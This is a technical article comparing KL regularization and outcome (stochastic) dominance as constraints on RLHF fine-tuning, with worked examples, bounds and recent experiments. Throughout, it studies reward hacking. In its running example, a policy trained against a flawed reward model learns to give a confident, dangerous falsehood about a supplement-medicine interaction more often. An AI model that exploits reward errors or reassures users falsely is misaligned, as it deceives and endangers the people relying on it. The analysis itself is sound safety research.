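# KL regularization toward a reference policy compared with outcome dominance over it

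## Two ways to tie a fine-tuned policy to its reference

KL regularization and outcome dominance are two requirements that a developer can place on an AI model during further training, both defined relative to the model before that training. KL regularization limits how far the probabilities of the model's actions may move. Outcome dominance doesn't restrict the actions themselves, but requires that, for any level of quality, the new model be no more likely than the old one to produce a result at or below that level. Developers have used KL regularization on language models for years, while outcome dominance is an old idea from economics that has only recently been applied to language-model training. Although both requirements use the old model as the yardstick, a model that satisfies one does not necessarily satisfy the other.

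### Policies, reward models and the reason for a tie

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. A language model is a policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here, an action usually means a whole response.

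Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which yields the base model, and then usually train it on example answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, the model generates responses, each response receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The model that enters this stage is the reference policy, π0, and the model that comes out is the fine-tuned policy, π. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, the reference is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

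For many tasks no formula can score a response, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to do it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, trained a reward model to predict the answers, and used its output as the score in reinforcement learning. People call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is a proxy reward, U. The outcome value, V, is how good the response really is by whatever standard the developer cares about.

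U and V differ, and training widens the gap because an algorithm that searches for high U will also find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and having labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until the two were anti-correlated.

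Training on reward alone also tends to destroy variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) identifies this "distribution collapse" as a flaw in the objective itself. The reference policy has neither problem to the same degree. It writes varied text, and its developers can find out how good that text is before they change anything, so it is a sensible standard for the new model. They still have to decide what exactly should stay the same, or at least get no worse.

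### KL divergence and the penalty built on it

The usual answer is the probabilities of the responses. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far they have moved:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y to a prompt. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

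Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a short one and a long one. The reference gives the short reply with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.1, and after training each has probability 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The short reply contributes a negative term because it has become rarer, but the total can never be negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives much of the theory of KL-regularized training from this fact. The order of the two policies matters. Averaging under the reference instead gives KL(π0‖π) = 0.368 nats. RLHF uses the version that averages under π. In that version, a policy that never gives the long reply has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, while one that always gives it has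 a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.303 nats. If the policy ever gives a reply that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite.

The standard objective subtracts this divergence from the average proxy reward:

maximize E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

with both terms averaged over the prompts used in training. The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat. One can also charge it response by response, replacing the reward U(y) with U(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), so that a response that has become ten times as probable pays 2.3β and one that has become rarer earns a small bonus. In the two-reply case, moving from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 raises the average reward by 0.4 times the long reply's advantage in U, and costs 0.511β. The move therefore beats staying put only if the long reply scores more than 1.28β above the short one. (The exact optimum has a closed form, the exponential tilt,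 in which π is proportional to π0·exp(U/β).)

The KL penalty came into the tuning of sequence models from control theory, where "KL control" means maximizing a reward while penalizing departures from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned to continue melodies and trained it further on rules of music theory, with a frozen copy of the original as the prior. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. They did not fully trust either the reward or the learned model, because hand-made rewards are often wrong and melodies learned from data alone tend to wander. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations of a text. A year later,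 Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty when they trained models to write summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL term to preserve some randomness in the output and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive in tone, and the researchers also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. That can work only because π0 already writes that way. When they let the policy move further from π0, it earned more reward and wrote less natural text. These aims all concern the quality of the output, but the KL term pursues them by constraining the policy's probabilities.

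The strength of the KL penalty, β, was hard to set from the beginning. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and had a controller adjust β by up to 2% at each step to reach it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as a return to a small fixed β, and says that many recipes for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers omit the KL term.

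### Outcome dominance

The other requirement starts from the outcome distribution, meaning the probabilities of the different values of V when a policy runs. The fine-tuned policy dominates the reference if, for every threshold t,

P(V ≤ t under π) ≤ P(V ≤ t under π0).

Statisticians and economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. The new policy must be no more likely than the reference to end at or below any given level of value. If the developer measures something undesirable, such as harm, instead of value, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference to reach or exceed any given level of it.

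Take a reference policy whose results have value 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Policy A produces them with probabilities 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and policy B with 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55. The cumulative probabilities are:

| Threshold t | Reference, P(V ≤ t) | Policy A, P(V ≤ t) | Policy B, P(V ≤ t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

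Policy A is at or below the reference in every row, so it dominates the reference. Policy B is much less likely than the reference to end at 1 or below, but more likely to end at 0, and that one row is enough to rule it out. A and B both average 1.2, compared with the reference's 1.0, so a developer who checked only for mean improvement could not tell them apart. The reference does not dominate B either. Dominance is a partial order, and many pairs of policies, including B and the reference, have no ranking under it.

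Economists wanted such an ordering because expected utility settles which of two uncertain prospects is better for a single person, but economists cannot observe utility, as the HET Website's *Riskiness* points out. They therefore looked for comparisons based on the prospects themselves. If one prospect dominates another, everyone who prefers more to less can accept that ranking, whatever the exact shape of their preferences. In the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, Levy finds uses of the idea as early as 1932 but dates its development and wide use from 1969–1970, the period of Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969). Choosing investments soon became a standard application, and much of Hadar and Russell's 1974 review, *Decision making with stochastic dominance*, is already about it.

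Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced the problem of finding the best portfolio among those that dominate a benchmark, and worked out conditions for a solution. In constrained optimization, a Lagrange multiplier weights a constraint against the objective. For a limit on KL divergence the multiplier is a single number, β, whereas for their dominance constraints it is a nondecreasing, concave utility function. The function is concave because the constraints use second-order dominance, which is weaker than first-order dominance and requires only that risk-averse people find the portfolio at least as good as the benchmark. They took up the first-order version in *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization* (2003).

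In language-model training, the reference policy serves as the benchmark. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier method that caps the average cost of a model's responses, where cost is a learned score for harmfulness. Because an average can hide rare and severe harms, they instead require the distribution of costs to be stochastically smaller than the reference's. They train with a relaxed version of this requirement because many pairs of distributions are incomparable under the strict order. They also keep the ordinary KL penalty in the same objective, so the two requirements can be used together.

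### What each requirement needs to know

A developer can compute a KL divergence from the probabilities that two models assign to the same responses, without judging which responses are good. To check dominance, someone must grade results from both models, or at least rank them from worse to better.

KL divergence ignores how good each result is, so it can be the same for a better policy and a worse one. In the small example above, policy A moved a tenth of the probability from the worst result to the best. Suppose a policy C does the reverse, with probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and each result comes from exactly one response. Then A and C have the same divergence from the reference, 0.034 nats, even though A dominates the reference and the reference dominates C. A model that answers every question equally well but in new words can also be very far from the reference in KL divergence,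 while its outcome distribution is unchanged.

This does not make dominance the better requirement in every case. Dominance depends entirely on V, which is hard to obtain in practice, whereas a KL penalty does not depend on anyone's grading. In place of V, Chittepu and colleagues use a cost model trained on people's judgements of harm, which can be wrong for the same reasons a reward model can.

### A running example

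A small example lets us compare the two requirements. A user asks whether a supplement is safe to take with a prescribed medicine. The model can avoid the question, give a correct but general answer, or give an excellent answer about that particular combination. Very rarely, it tells the user that the combination is safe when it is dangerous. Raters like confident reassurance, so the reward model has learned to score it highly.

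| Response type | Reference probability | Outcome value V | Proxy reward U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 0.699 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pleasing falsehood | 0.001 | −10 | 4 |

U equals V for the first three types, so the reward model is right about 99.9% of what the reference policy writes. It is wrong about the falsehood, which it ranks highest when it should rank lowest. This error barely changes the average under the reference policy, where V averages 0.699 + 0.200 − 0.010 = 0.889 and U averages 0.699 + 0.200 + 0.004 = 0.903.

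The KL-regularized objective allows a fine-tuned policy to have any probabilities, provided that the gain in U is at least β times the divergence. Only outcome dominance uses the V column, and it doesn't use the U column. Its thresholds limit the new probabilities: at most 0.001 for the falsehood, at most 0.201 for the falsehood and the unhelpful answer together, and at least 0.10 for the excellent answer.

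## What a bound on KL divergence guarantees about outcomes

KL divergence doesn't depend on V, but a bound on it still limits how much outcomes can change, because every outcome comes from a response. If a fine-tuned policy gives responses with almost the same probabilities as the reference, its outcomes can't be very different. How different they can be depends on whether we measure the probability of a single event or the average outcome, and on whether the bound applies on average across responses or to every response.

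### How much likelier an event can become

Take any event that depends on the response, such as the pleasing falsehood about the supplement. Let p be its probability under π0 and q its probability under π. The sum that defines KL divergence runs over all responses, so we can split it into the responses that produce the event and those that don't. It then becomes

KL(π‖π0) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·KL_in + (1−q)·KL_out,

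where KL_in compares how the two policies choose among the responses that produce the event, and KL_out does the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative, so

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(π‖π0).

The left side is the KL divergence for a policy with only two replies, as in the earlier example of short and long replies. A policy can reach this limit exactly by raising the total probability of the event while keeping the relative probabilities of replies the same within the event and outside it.

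By the data-processing inequality, two distributions that go through the same process can't end up further apart in KL divergence than they started. Grading is such a process, even if the grader is partly random, as long as it treats both policies alike. So π's outcome distribution is at most as far from the reference's as its response distribution is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same inequality to relate the responses of two policies to their rewards.

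Solving for q gives the highest probability that an event can reach within a given KL limit:

| Event | Under π0 | Within 0.01 nats | Within 0.1 nats | Within 1 nat | Nats to make it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 10% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 68.9% | 2.3 |
| Pleasing falsehood | 0.1% | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22.1% | 6.9 |
| One-in-a-million event | 0.0001% | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 |

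With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can become about 95,000 times as likely, which gives it a probability of about 9.5%. Rarity offers limited protection because the bound depends on it only logarithmically. A simpler, slightly looser form of the bound is q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p), where p is the event's probability under the reference policy and q is its probability under the new policy. Even for a one-in-a-trillion event, the maximum probability at 1 nat is still 4.3%. The bound rules out an event completely only if p = 0, since any positive q would then make the divergence infinite. Few events meet this condition, because language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability.

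Developers usually average the divergence over prompts, and the bound then limits the event's average probability over those prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 0.01 nats may have moved by 1 nat on 1% of the prompts, where the ceilings for 1 nat apply. A penalty doesn't set a limit in advance, but if π does at least as well as π0 on the regularized objective, its divergence is at most its gain in average U divided by β. In the supplement example, U averages 0.903 under the reference and can't exceed 4, so the divergence can't exceed 3.1/β nats.

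### How far the average can fall

If V always lies within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality is enough. It states that no event's probability can differ between the two policies by more than √(KL/2), and it follows that

|E_π[V] − E_π0[V]| ≤ R·√(KL/2).

Mroueh also gives this bound, but objects that it doesn't suit reward models, most of which can output any number. He replaces the fixed range with the assumption that the value is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter σ². Roughly, this means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The precise condition is that ln E_π0[exp(λ(V−m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where m is the reference's average.

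The derivation is short. For any function f of the response, the divergence between π and the policy proportional to π0·exp(f) can't be negative. Writing that out gives

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln E_π0[exp(f)].

Now set f = λ(m − V) for some positive λ. The sub-Gaussian condition turns the right side into at most KL + λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2·KL)/σ, gives

m − E_π[V] ≤ √(2σ²·KL(π‖π0)).

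The same argument with the opposite sign limits how far the average can rise, which is the direction Mroueh wanted to explain. Researchers had observed that the average proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh showed that if the reference policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, this square-root growth is an upper bound for any algorithm. For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. If the low-reward tail is heavy enough, the average can fall without limit even when the divergence is arbitrarily small.

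The inequality for f also yields a guarantee about the penalty. Put f = (U − V)/β and rearrange:

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) − β·ln E_π0[exp((U − V)/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the regularized objective. The last term measures how much U overrates responses, weighted by the reference's probabilities. In the supplement example, U overrates only the falsehood, by 14. With β = 5, the last term is 0.077, so any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the regularized objective has an average V of at least 0.903 − 0.077 = 0.826. With β = 2, the term is 1.48 and the lower bound drops to −0.58. If a developer knows only that training didn't lower the objective, this bound can't exceed the reference's average V of 0.889, however large β is.

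Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a related result for a wide class of regularizers. A policy that is optimal under the regularized objective is also optimal against an adversary who substitutes the worst possible reward but incurs a penalty for departing from the original. This protects against reward model errors for which the adversary's penalty is small. With KL regularization, that penalty is the last term in the inequality above, so it is small for an error of 14 points on a rare response only when β is large.

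### The exact worst case

Pinsker's bound is loose, and the theory of financial risk has an exact answer. Let C = −V be the cost of an outcome. The highest expected cost that any policy can reach within d nats of the reference is

max{ E_π[C] : KL(π‖π0) ≤ d } = min over t > 0 of (1/t)·( ln E_π0[exp(tC)] + d ).

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced this quantity as a risk measure. In the notation of *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020), a confidence level α corresponds to the set of distributions with divergence at most −ln(1−α), so a limit of d nats corresponds to α = 1 − exp(−d). The identity first covered bounded costs, and *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) extended it to every cost whose moment-generating function E[exp(tC)] exists for all t.

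*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives the worst-case policy as one with probabilities proportional to π0·exp(tC). This exponential tilt has the same form as the policy that KL-regularized training produces, so the most harmful policy within a KL limit is the one a developer would get by using the cost C as the reward in that training. The tilt only reweights outcomes that π0 already produces, so outcomes that π0 never produces don't affect the worst case, however harmful they are. The paper treats this as a blind spot, because a reference distribution estimated from past experience may omit outcomes that can happen. For a policy π under a finite KL limit, however, it is a protection, because π can't produce those outcomes either.

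For the supplement example, the lowest possible averages of V are:

| KL limit (nats) | Confidence level | Lowest average V by Pinsker | Exact lowest average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.040 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | −1.79 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 63.2% | −7.60 | −1.57 |

Each exact figure is a true worst case because some policy attains it, and every one is below 0.889 except in the row for zero nats. Delbaen (2015) notes in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* that the measure equals the plain average when no divergence is allowed and approaches the worst possible outcome as the limit grows without bound. For a small limit d, the permitted drop is about √(2·Var(V)·d), where Var(V) is the variance of V under the reference policy, so tightening the limit tenfold shrinks the drop only about threefold.

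So all these results guarantee that outcomes won't become much worse, but none guarantees that they will be no worse unless the divergence is exactly zero. The difference matters even more for outcome dominance. Doubling the probability of the falsehood from 0.001 to 0.002 produces a divergence of only 0.0004 nats but is enough to break dominance at the lowest threshold. A KL limit tight enough to exclude this change would also exclude almost everything that training is for, since even small improvements produce about as much divergence.

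### A cap on every response

A developer can instead limit each response separately by requiring π(y) ≤ k·π0(y) for all y. This density-ratio cap is stricter than a limit on the average log ratio, and it implies KL(π‖π0) ≤ ln k. Summing the inequality over the responses in an event shows that no event can be more than k times as likely under π as it is under π0.

A policy that can give each response at most k times its reference probability does the most harm by giving the most harmful response that maximum, then the next most harmful, and so on until its probabilities sum to 1. These responses make up the worst 1/k of the reference's outcomes. The highest possible expected harm is therefore the average harm over that fraction, which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a standard measure in finance. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* derives the entropic version as the tightest upper bound on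 CVaR that Chernoff's inequality, a standard tail bound, can give.

The cap can give a much stronger guarantee than the average limit. With k = e, about 2.72, a policy under the cap is also within 1 nat of the reference. In the supplement example, the average V of such a policy can't fall below 0.43, whereas a policy with only the 1-nat average limit can reach −1.57. The cap holds the probability of the falsehood to 0.27%, compared with 22.1% under the average limit. An average limit lets a policy stay close to the reference on common responses while making a rare, disastrous response much more likely.

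Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* defines a quantilizer as a policy that ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction 1/k, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the reference's probabilities. Each response it keeps becomes k times as likely as under the reference, and the others are never chosen. No policy that makes every response at most k times as likely as the reference does has a higher average proxy reward. For any non-negative measure of harm, including one nobody has thought of, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k times the reference's.

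Suppose k = 10 in the supplement example. The falsehood has the highest U, so the quantilizer gives it 1% of the time, ten times as often as the reference does. The other 99% of its answers are excellent, and average V rises from 0.889 to 1.88. This is a far better assistant by most standards, but it doesn't dominate the reference because it gives the falsehood more often. A KL bound of the same size, 2.3 nats, limits only the average log ratio, so a policy could satisfy it and give the falsehood 43% of the time. A quantilizer is a good choice when the reference rarely does anything terrible and the developer can tolerate k times that rate.

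### What the penalty prevents in practice

The divergences measured in language-model training are often so large that these worst-case bounds guarantee nearly nothing. At 9 nats, for example, any event with a reference probability above about one in 8,000 could in principle become certain. If the penalty helps at such distances, it must be because training raises U rather than directly lowering V. U usually agrees with V on responses like the reference's, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such responses. Whether this works has to be tested empirically, and the answer differs from one failure to another.

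A KL bound gives more reassurance about collapse into degenerate text than about the other failures. A policy that always writes the same response y has a divergence of ln(1/π0(y)) from the reference. That is about 35 nats for a sensible 50-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 under the reference, and it would be far more for repetitive nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues saw text become less natural as they weakened the KL regularization. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained several models for safety, fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics at many strengths without a KL penalty, and scored their helpfulness. Helpfulness fell as the divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and nearly collapsed in every model at around 0.3 nats per token. Stronger training caused both the divergence and the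 collapse, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares exploitation of a reward model with and without the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger model judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person. The reference policy won 25.6% of the time. The "pessimistic" rows show results for the reward model that Xu and colleagues propose as an alternative to relying on the penalty.

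| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, training produced a policy clearly better than the reference when the KL penalty was used and much worse than the reference when it wasn't. To make the reward model pessimistic, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 64 summaries per post from the starting policy and picked the one with the highest reward. They then trained the reward model to lower that summary's score relative to the reference's, while still agreeing with the human comparisons in its training data. This removes much of the undeserved reward that a policy could find. With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty did harm because it kept the policy away from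 good summaries that were far from the reference.

I would not conclude from this that a developer can do without a reference. The pessimistic reward model is anchored to one, and the method's theoretical guarantee covers only comparisons with policies that the preference data represents well. The experiments also used small models and fixed preference data, and the gap between 40.8% and 40.2% is too small to mean much. The result on film reviews is stronger. The model that produced the training preferences also did the final scoring, so the true reward was available, and the pessimistic method without a penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a penalty.

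The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, improved performance on the new task but worsened it on the old ones. Reinforcement learning produced similar gains and left the old skills almost unchanged. To find out why, the researchers built an image task small enough to train to completion many times. Divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image experiments and 71% in the language models. When they constructed labels that solved the image task with the least possible divergence, supervised training on those labels caused even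 less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

This supports staying close to the reference, but it isn't evidence for the penalty, since the reinforcement-learning runs didn't use one. The 96% is also for KL(π0‖π), which reverses the order used in the penalty, although the penalty's order did nearly as well in the image task, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small divergence to the model learning from its own responses, so that each update reweights responses it already produces. They prove that, in a simplified setting with pass-or-fail rewards, this leads to the policy closest to the reference among all those that solve the task.

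In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty itself. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Models trained with β = 0.05 gained and forgot about as much as those trained with β = 0, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The difference between GRPO and supervised training was much larger. On the puzzles, supervised training lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on other tasks by 36.4 points, while GRPO did not lower it. Chen and colleagues also found that divergence did not always predict forgetting in their setting. I think the two papers agree on the practical point that learning from the model's own responses prevents most of the forgetting, and the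 penalty usually adds little.

These experiments suggest that the KL penalty matters most when a learned reward model can be fooled, and much less when a program can check the answer. This fits the RLHF Book's observation that many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty. In recent research, the choice depends on what else protects the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues use a simple success-or-failure reward with no KL penalty, and Xu and colleagues omit the penalty because their reward model is already conservative. Sabbaghi and colleagues keep it, and also use KL divergence elsewhere in their method for a different purpose.

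### Training against every policy within reach

A KL bound can be used to protect a model from later changes. Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, which can erase safety training or skills that the task doesn't reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the later model will stay within some KL distance ρ of the one they release. They therefore train the released model to maximise the lowest reward of any policy within that distance. That distance is measured from the policy in training, while the ordinary KL penalty still ties that policy to its own reference.

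Searching through all later policies would be hopeless, but the worst case has the closed form given above. The objective becomes

−λ·ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

averaged over prompts, where r is the reward and λ sets the degree of caution. A small λ gives low-reward responses great weight, and a very large one gives back the ordinary average. For small ρ, the worst case is about the average reward minus √(2ρ·Var(r)), so the method accepts a slightly lower average in return for fewer bad responses. The limit ρ applies to the average over prompts, which leaves the later model free to change a lot on the prompts of its new task.

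In the main skills test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics until it solved about 73% of a test set, once with GRPO and once with their robust method. They then fine-tuned both versions on 25,000 programming examples. Both reached about 62% on a programming test, but the GRPO version fell to 42.3% on mathematics, while the robust version, at the best λ, fell to 64.5%. In the safety experiments, robust models also refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models after fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics. The robust models learned the new mathematics about as well as the GRPO models, so they hadn't stayed safer merely by changing less.

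This caution was a disadvantage early in fine-tuning. While the fine-tuned model was still very close to the released one, the GRPO version had the higher safety reward because GRPO had optimized the plain average. The robust version overtook it only at greater distances. Limiting KL divergence made the loss in mathematics smaller, as the theory allows, but even the robust mathematics model ended up more than eight points worse than before.

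## How outcomes can get worse while KL divergence stays small

Ordinary training can make outcomes worse while staying within a limit on KL divergence, even if nobody intends harm. This can happen in three ways. First, KL divergence measures the size of a change regardless of whether it improves outcomes, so the limit treats a change for the worse the same as an equally large change for the better. Second, a reward model can overrate responses that the reference almost never gives, and training then makes them common. Third, if rewards or harms have heavy tails, a tiny shift in probability can change the average greatly.

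### KL divergence has no direction

In the earlier example with three outcome values, policies A and C were equally far from the reference, although A was better than the reference and C was worse. In KL-regularized training, the direction comes from the proxy reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on fine-tuning image generators, compare any two samples under the exponential tilt:

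π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) · exp( (U(y₁) − U(y₂))/β ).

If the reference produces both samples equally often, the first factor is 1 and only the proxy reward determines which one the policy favors. If the reward model scores the worse sample one point higher, the policy produces it 7.4 times as often as the better one at β = 0.5, 2.7 times as often at β = 1, and 1.2 times as often at β = 5. A larger penalty brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so it weakens the effect of the reward model's mistake without correcting it.

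He and colleagues use the example of a reward for legible text in images. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this reward, but the pictures became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. They conclude that only samples with an undeserved reward need a penalty. To find these samples, they compare each sample's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. They then apply the KL penalty where the proxy's rank is suspiciously high, and report that penalizing about 10% of the samples was enough. This restores some direction to the penalty, provided that the other reward models don't make the same mistake as the proxy. In the supplement example, a second model trained on the same raters' judgments would probably also reward confident reassurance.

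He and colleagues also replace the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty toward a fixed reference holds back good samples that the reference rarely produced. After each replacement, the penalty limits only the distance from the latest copy, so the bounds relative to the original model no longer apply.

### Rare bad responses become common

For the supplement example, the exponential tilt gives these exact results under a KL penalty:

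| β | KL (nats) | Unhelpful | Ordinary | Excellent | Falsehood | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 20.0% | 69.9% | 10.0% | 0.10% | 0.903 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 16.6% | 70.8% | 12.4% | 0.18% | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 12.3% | 70.6% | 16.7% | 0.45% | 1.058 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 65.7% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 1.243 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 21.6% | 2.029 | −0.99 |

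At β = 1, the average outcome value is 0.979, up from 0.889 under the reference policy. Excellent answers are two and a half times as common and unhelpful ones have fallen by two-thirds, but falsehoods are 19 times as common. At β = 0.5, falsehoods make up more than a fifth of all answers, and the average outcome is far worse than the reference policy's, even though the average proxy reward has more than doubled.

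The divergence gives little warning, because most of it comes from the improvement. At β = 1, the rise in excellent answers contributes 0.24 nats to the sum and the rise in falsehoods only 0.055, because falsehoods are still rare. (The other two answer types, which became rarer, contribute negative terms.)

No finite β gives outcome dominance here. The falsehood has the highest proxy reward, so the tilt always raises its probability above 0.1%, even at β = 5, where the policy is only 0.006 nats from the reference. At β = 1 the policy is better than the reference at every threshold except the lowest, where there is a reverse gap, a part of the outcome distribution in which the fine-tuned policy is worse. At β = 0.5 the gap has widened, and the probability of an unhelpful answer or a falsehood is 23.0%, compared with 20.1% under the reference.

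Average true reward is a poor way to detect this failure. He and colleagues call a proxy hackable relative to a reference if some policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference. If a developer applied the same comparison to the policy at β = 1, the policy would pass, because its average true reward is no lower than the reference's.

### Why samples from the reference don't reveal the error

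Checking the reward model against expert grades before training can miss its errors if the graded responses come from the reference policy, because the reward model will already score most of those responses correctly. The developer corrects the reward model only where its scores differ from the experts' grades. In the supplement example, there is a 61% chance that 500 graded answers would contain no falsehoods.

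Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study which responses the experts should grade. They bound how far a policy trained on the corrected reward r falls short, on the KL-regularized objective, of one trained on the true value V:

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) · (largest ratio of π to ρ) · Var_ρ(V − r).

Here ρ is the distribution of the graded responses, and the ratio covers every policy on a path between the one trained on r and the one trained on V. (The paper's β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so the factor appears there as β/2.) The variance measures the error that remains on responses like the graded ones, and it can be small even when the ratio is huge. If the graded responses are sampled from the reference policy and the reward model is uncorrected, the ratio in the supplement example is at least 216 at β = 0.5, because training makes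 the falsehood 216 times as common.

They then analyze a model with one good output and K bad ones. The reference gives a bad output with a total probability of ε, spread evenly over the K. The true value is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, but the proxy gives the bad ones a bonus of γ. Under the reference, the proxy's mean squared error is only ε(1+γ)², so it looks accurate. After training, the bad outputs have probability

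ε·exp(γ/β) / ( ε·exp(γ/β) + 1 − ε ),

which reaches one half when β = γ/ln((1−ε)/ε). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 3, that is β = 0.43.

In this model a grade corrects the proxy only for the output that received it, so the developer has to find all K bad outputs. Finding them by sampling from the reference takes on the order of (K/ε)·ln K grades, and no sampling scheme can do it with fewer than about K·ln K. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, about half of the bad outputs would on average still be ungraded after 71,000 grades on samples from the reference. The scheme that Dandapanthula and colleagues propose finds all of them with 95% probability after about 1,540 grades, provided β is small enough for the errors to matter.

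The method is called envelope sampling. The developer first trains a trial policy on the uncorrected proxy, then draws responses from it, keeping a larger share of the rare ones, and sends them to the experts. After correcting the proxy, the developer trains the real policy, starting again from the reference. The reweighting matters because the trial policy may concentrate on the most overrated responses or may have abandoned ordinary responses that the proxy underrates. In its exact form, the envelope weights each response by the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a set distance of the proxy. The guarantee assumes that the true value lies within that distance, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be verified.

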